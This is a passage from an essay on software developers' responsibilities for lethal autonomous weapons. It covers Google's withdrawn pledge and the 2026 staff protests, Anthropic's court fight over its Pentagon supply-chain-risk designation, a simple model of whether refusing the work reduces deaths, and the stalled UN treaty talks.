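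Asaro welcomed the decision because he thought it would slow an arms race. He also suggested a commercial motive in Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, since Google needs people to trust it with their data. That July, supporters of a ban launched a wider pledge. Signatories promised not to help make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to support anyone else in doing so. Scientific American counted 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals who signed.

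Google removed its promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. He co-wrote the post that explained the change, which cited global competition in AI.

In April 2026 Google's staff protested again, this time over a contract to put its Gemini models on classified military networks. More than 600 people signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* quotes them as saying that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. Google still signed the contract within hours. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026)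 reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, later left over the company's current military contracts.

The letter contains a serious argument against relying on planning. According to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026), the signatories wanted Google to reject all classified work because otherwise harmful uses could occur without their knowing about them or being able to stop them. Logs and incident reports are no use to a developer who isn't allowed to see them. Staff with security clearance could read them for the company if the contract provided for it. Without such an arrangement, a developer of classified systems can plan for the first version but will learn little from its failures.

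### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account of its dispute with the Pentagon. By that account, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy, and that September it demanded that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

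Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was at least partly about timing. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's view that AI is not yet reliable enough to be used safely in them. This is in effect a condition for stopping work, but it is vague unless Anthropic says what test result would change its mind.

The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

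| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Defence Secretary Hegseth makes the designations; a federal judge in California temporarily blocks a government ban on Claude |
| April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation while it hears the case |
| 27 August | The California judge strikes down the designation before her |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other by two votes to one |
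| 13 October | Anthropic asks the Washington court to reconsider |
| 18 November | The government asks it not to |

The courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that openly enforcing a contract was neither. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude not to do certain things counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

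MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear a defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage". The US Army once raised much the same objection to a safety switch on nuclear warheads. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly built in safety restrictions. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

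Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the September ruling still stood when the government opposed the rehearing. The ruling does not make safeguards unlawful. A map boundary that the Pentagon orders is part of the product, so nobody would call it manipulation. The risk comes from limits the buyer doesn't want. An American developer who wants strong limits should therefore try to get them into the requirements at the start. If the buyer refuses, the developer should expect to lose the contract, which could put a company that sells only to the Pentagon out of business.

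### Whether someone less careful takes over

The usual argument against refusing the work is that somebody else will do it, and do it worse. Others usually do take it on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Project Maven among the military systems in use, years after Google left the project. On 1 May 2026, about two months after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

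It is less clear that the replacements are worse. Let a be the number of people a weapon would wrongly kill if a careful developer built it, b the number if the replacement did, and q the chance that a replacement turns up. Refusing reduces expected deaths when q × b is less than a, or:

q < a/b

If a careful developer's weapon would cause half as many deaths as a replacement's, refusing to build it reduces expected deaths only when the chance of a replacement is below 50%. If the army would strip out the careful developer's safeguards anyway, the number of deaths would be the same whoever built the weapon, and refusing reduces expected deaths unless a replacement is certain. So a programmer's decision should depend heavily on whether the army will keep the safeguards. This calculation doesn't count soldiers and civilians whom the weapon might save, and counting them would favour staying.

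With eight suppliers available, q is close to 1 for general-purpose AI. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of refusing, all eight would refuse only 43% of the time. One engineer's resignation changes very little unless the engineer has rare skills or persuades others to leave too. A pledge is meant to solve this problem by getting many people to refuse together, but it works only if those who could take over the work also sign and keep their word.

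The reported terms of the work became looser, though nothing published shows that Google's engineers are less careful than Anthropic's. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, Google's contract rules out autonomous weapons "without human oversight" but gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Anthropic had ruled out fully autonomous weapons altogether. If the customer decides what counts as oversight, Google's restriction may prevent very little.

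Programmers can also refuse to work on autonomous weapons because they think the work is wrong, regardless of who would replace them. They can still help with test standards, investigations or treaty drafts. Programmers who stay can decide in advance when they would leave.

### What the law asks of developers

International law imposes very few direct obligations on programmers. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, but it is addressed mainly to states and the people who fight. Most states are bound by treaty to check, when developing or buying a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful. In 2023 the CCW's expert group agreed that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems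 adopts 2023 report*.

Developers take on these duties through contracts. A page from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, describes procurement as the stage when officials specify how people and machines will interact, carry out legal reviews and arrange tests. A developer who never receives such requirements may break no law by leaving out the safeguards.

New rules may say less about design than once seemed likely. By the time the expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, but Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening the group's report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version leaves out references to design and development, as well as to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the properties programmers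 have most control over.

The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Turkey's delegation said this created no new legal standards, according to a United Nations transcript. In *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed an earlier draft's statement that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That statement rules out blaming the software but leaves open how a commander and a developer should share the blame.

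The CCW's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states cut back the proposed text during the last night. A majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and reportedly to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 the states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions".

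About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters the path to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold thinks states that want one will have to look outside the CCW. They would have plenty of support, since 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

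A drone maker who updates its software every two weeks will release about fifty versions before the experts finish, and the result may not be binding. Developers who don't want to wait could design for the strictest rules that states are seriously discussing, by leaving out software that recognizes people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. They would then have little to change if such rules were adopted, though they might lose customers to companies that hadn't done this.

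American law gives military contractors a limited incentive to disclose hazards. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally protected from lawsuits over a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This encourages developers to report the dangers they find but not to look for more, because a company that runs fewer tests will know of fewer dangers to report.
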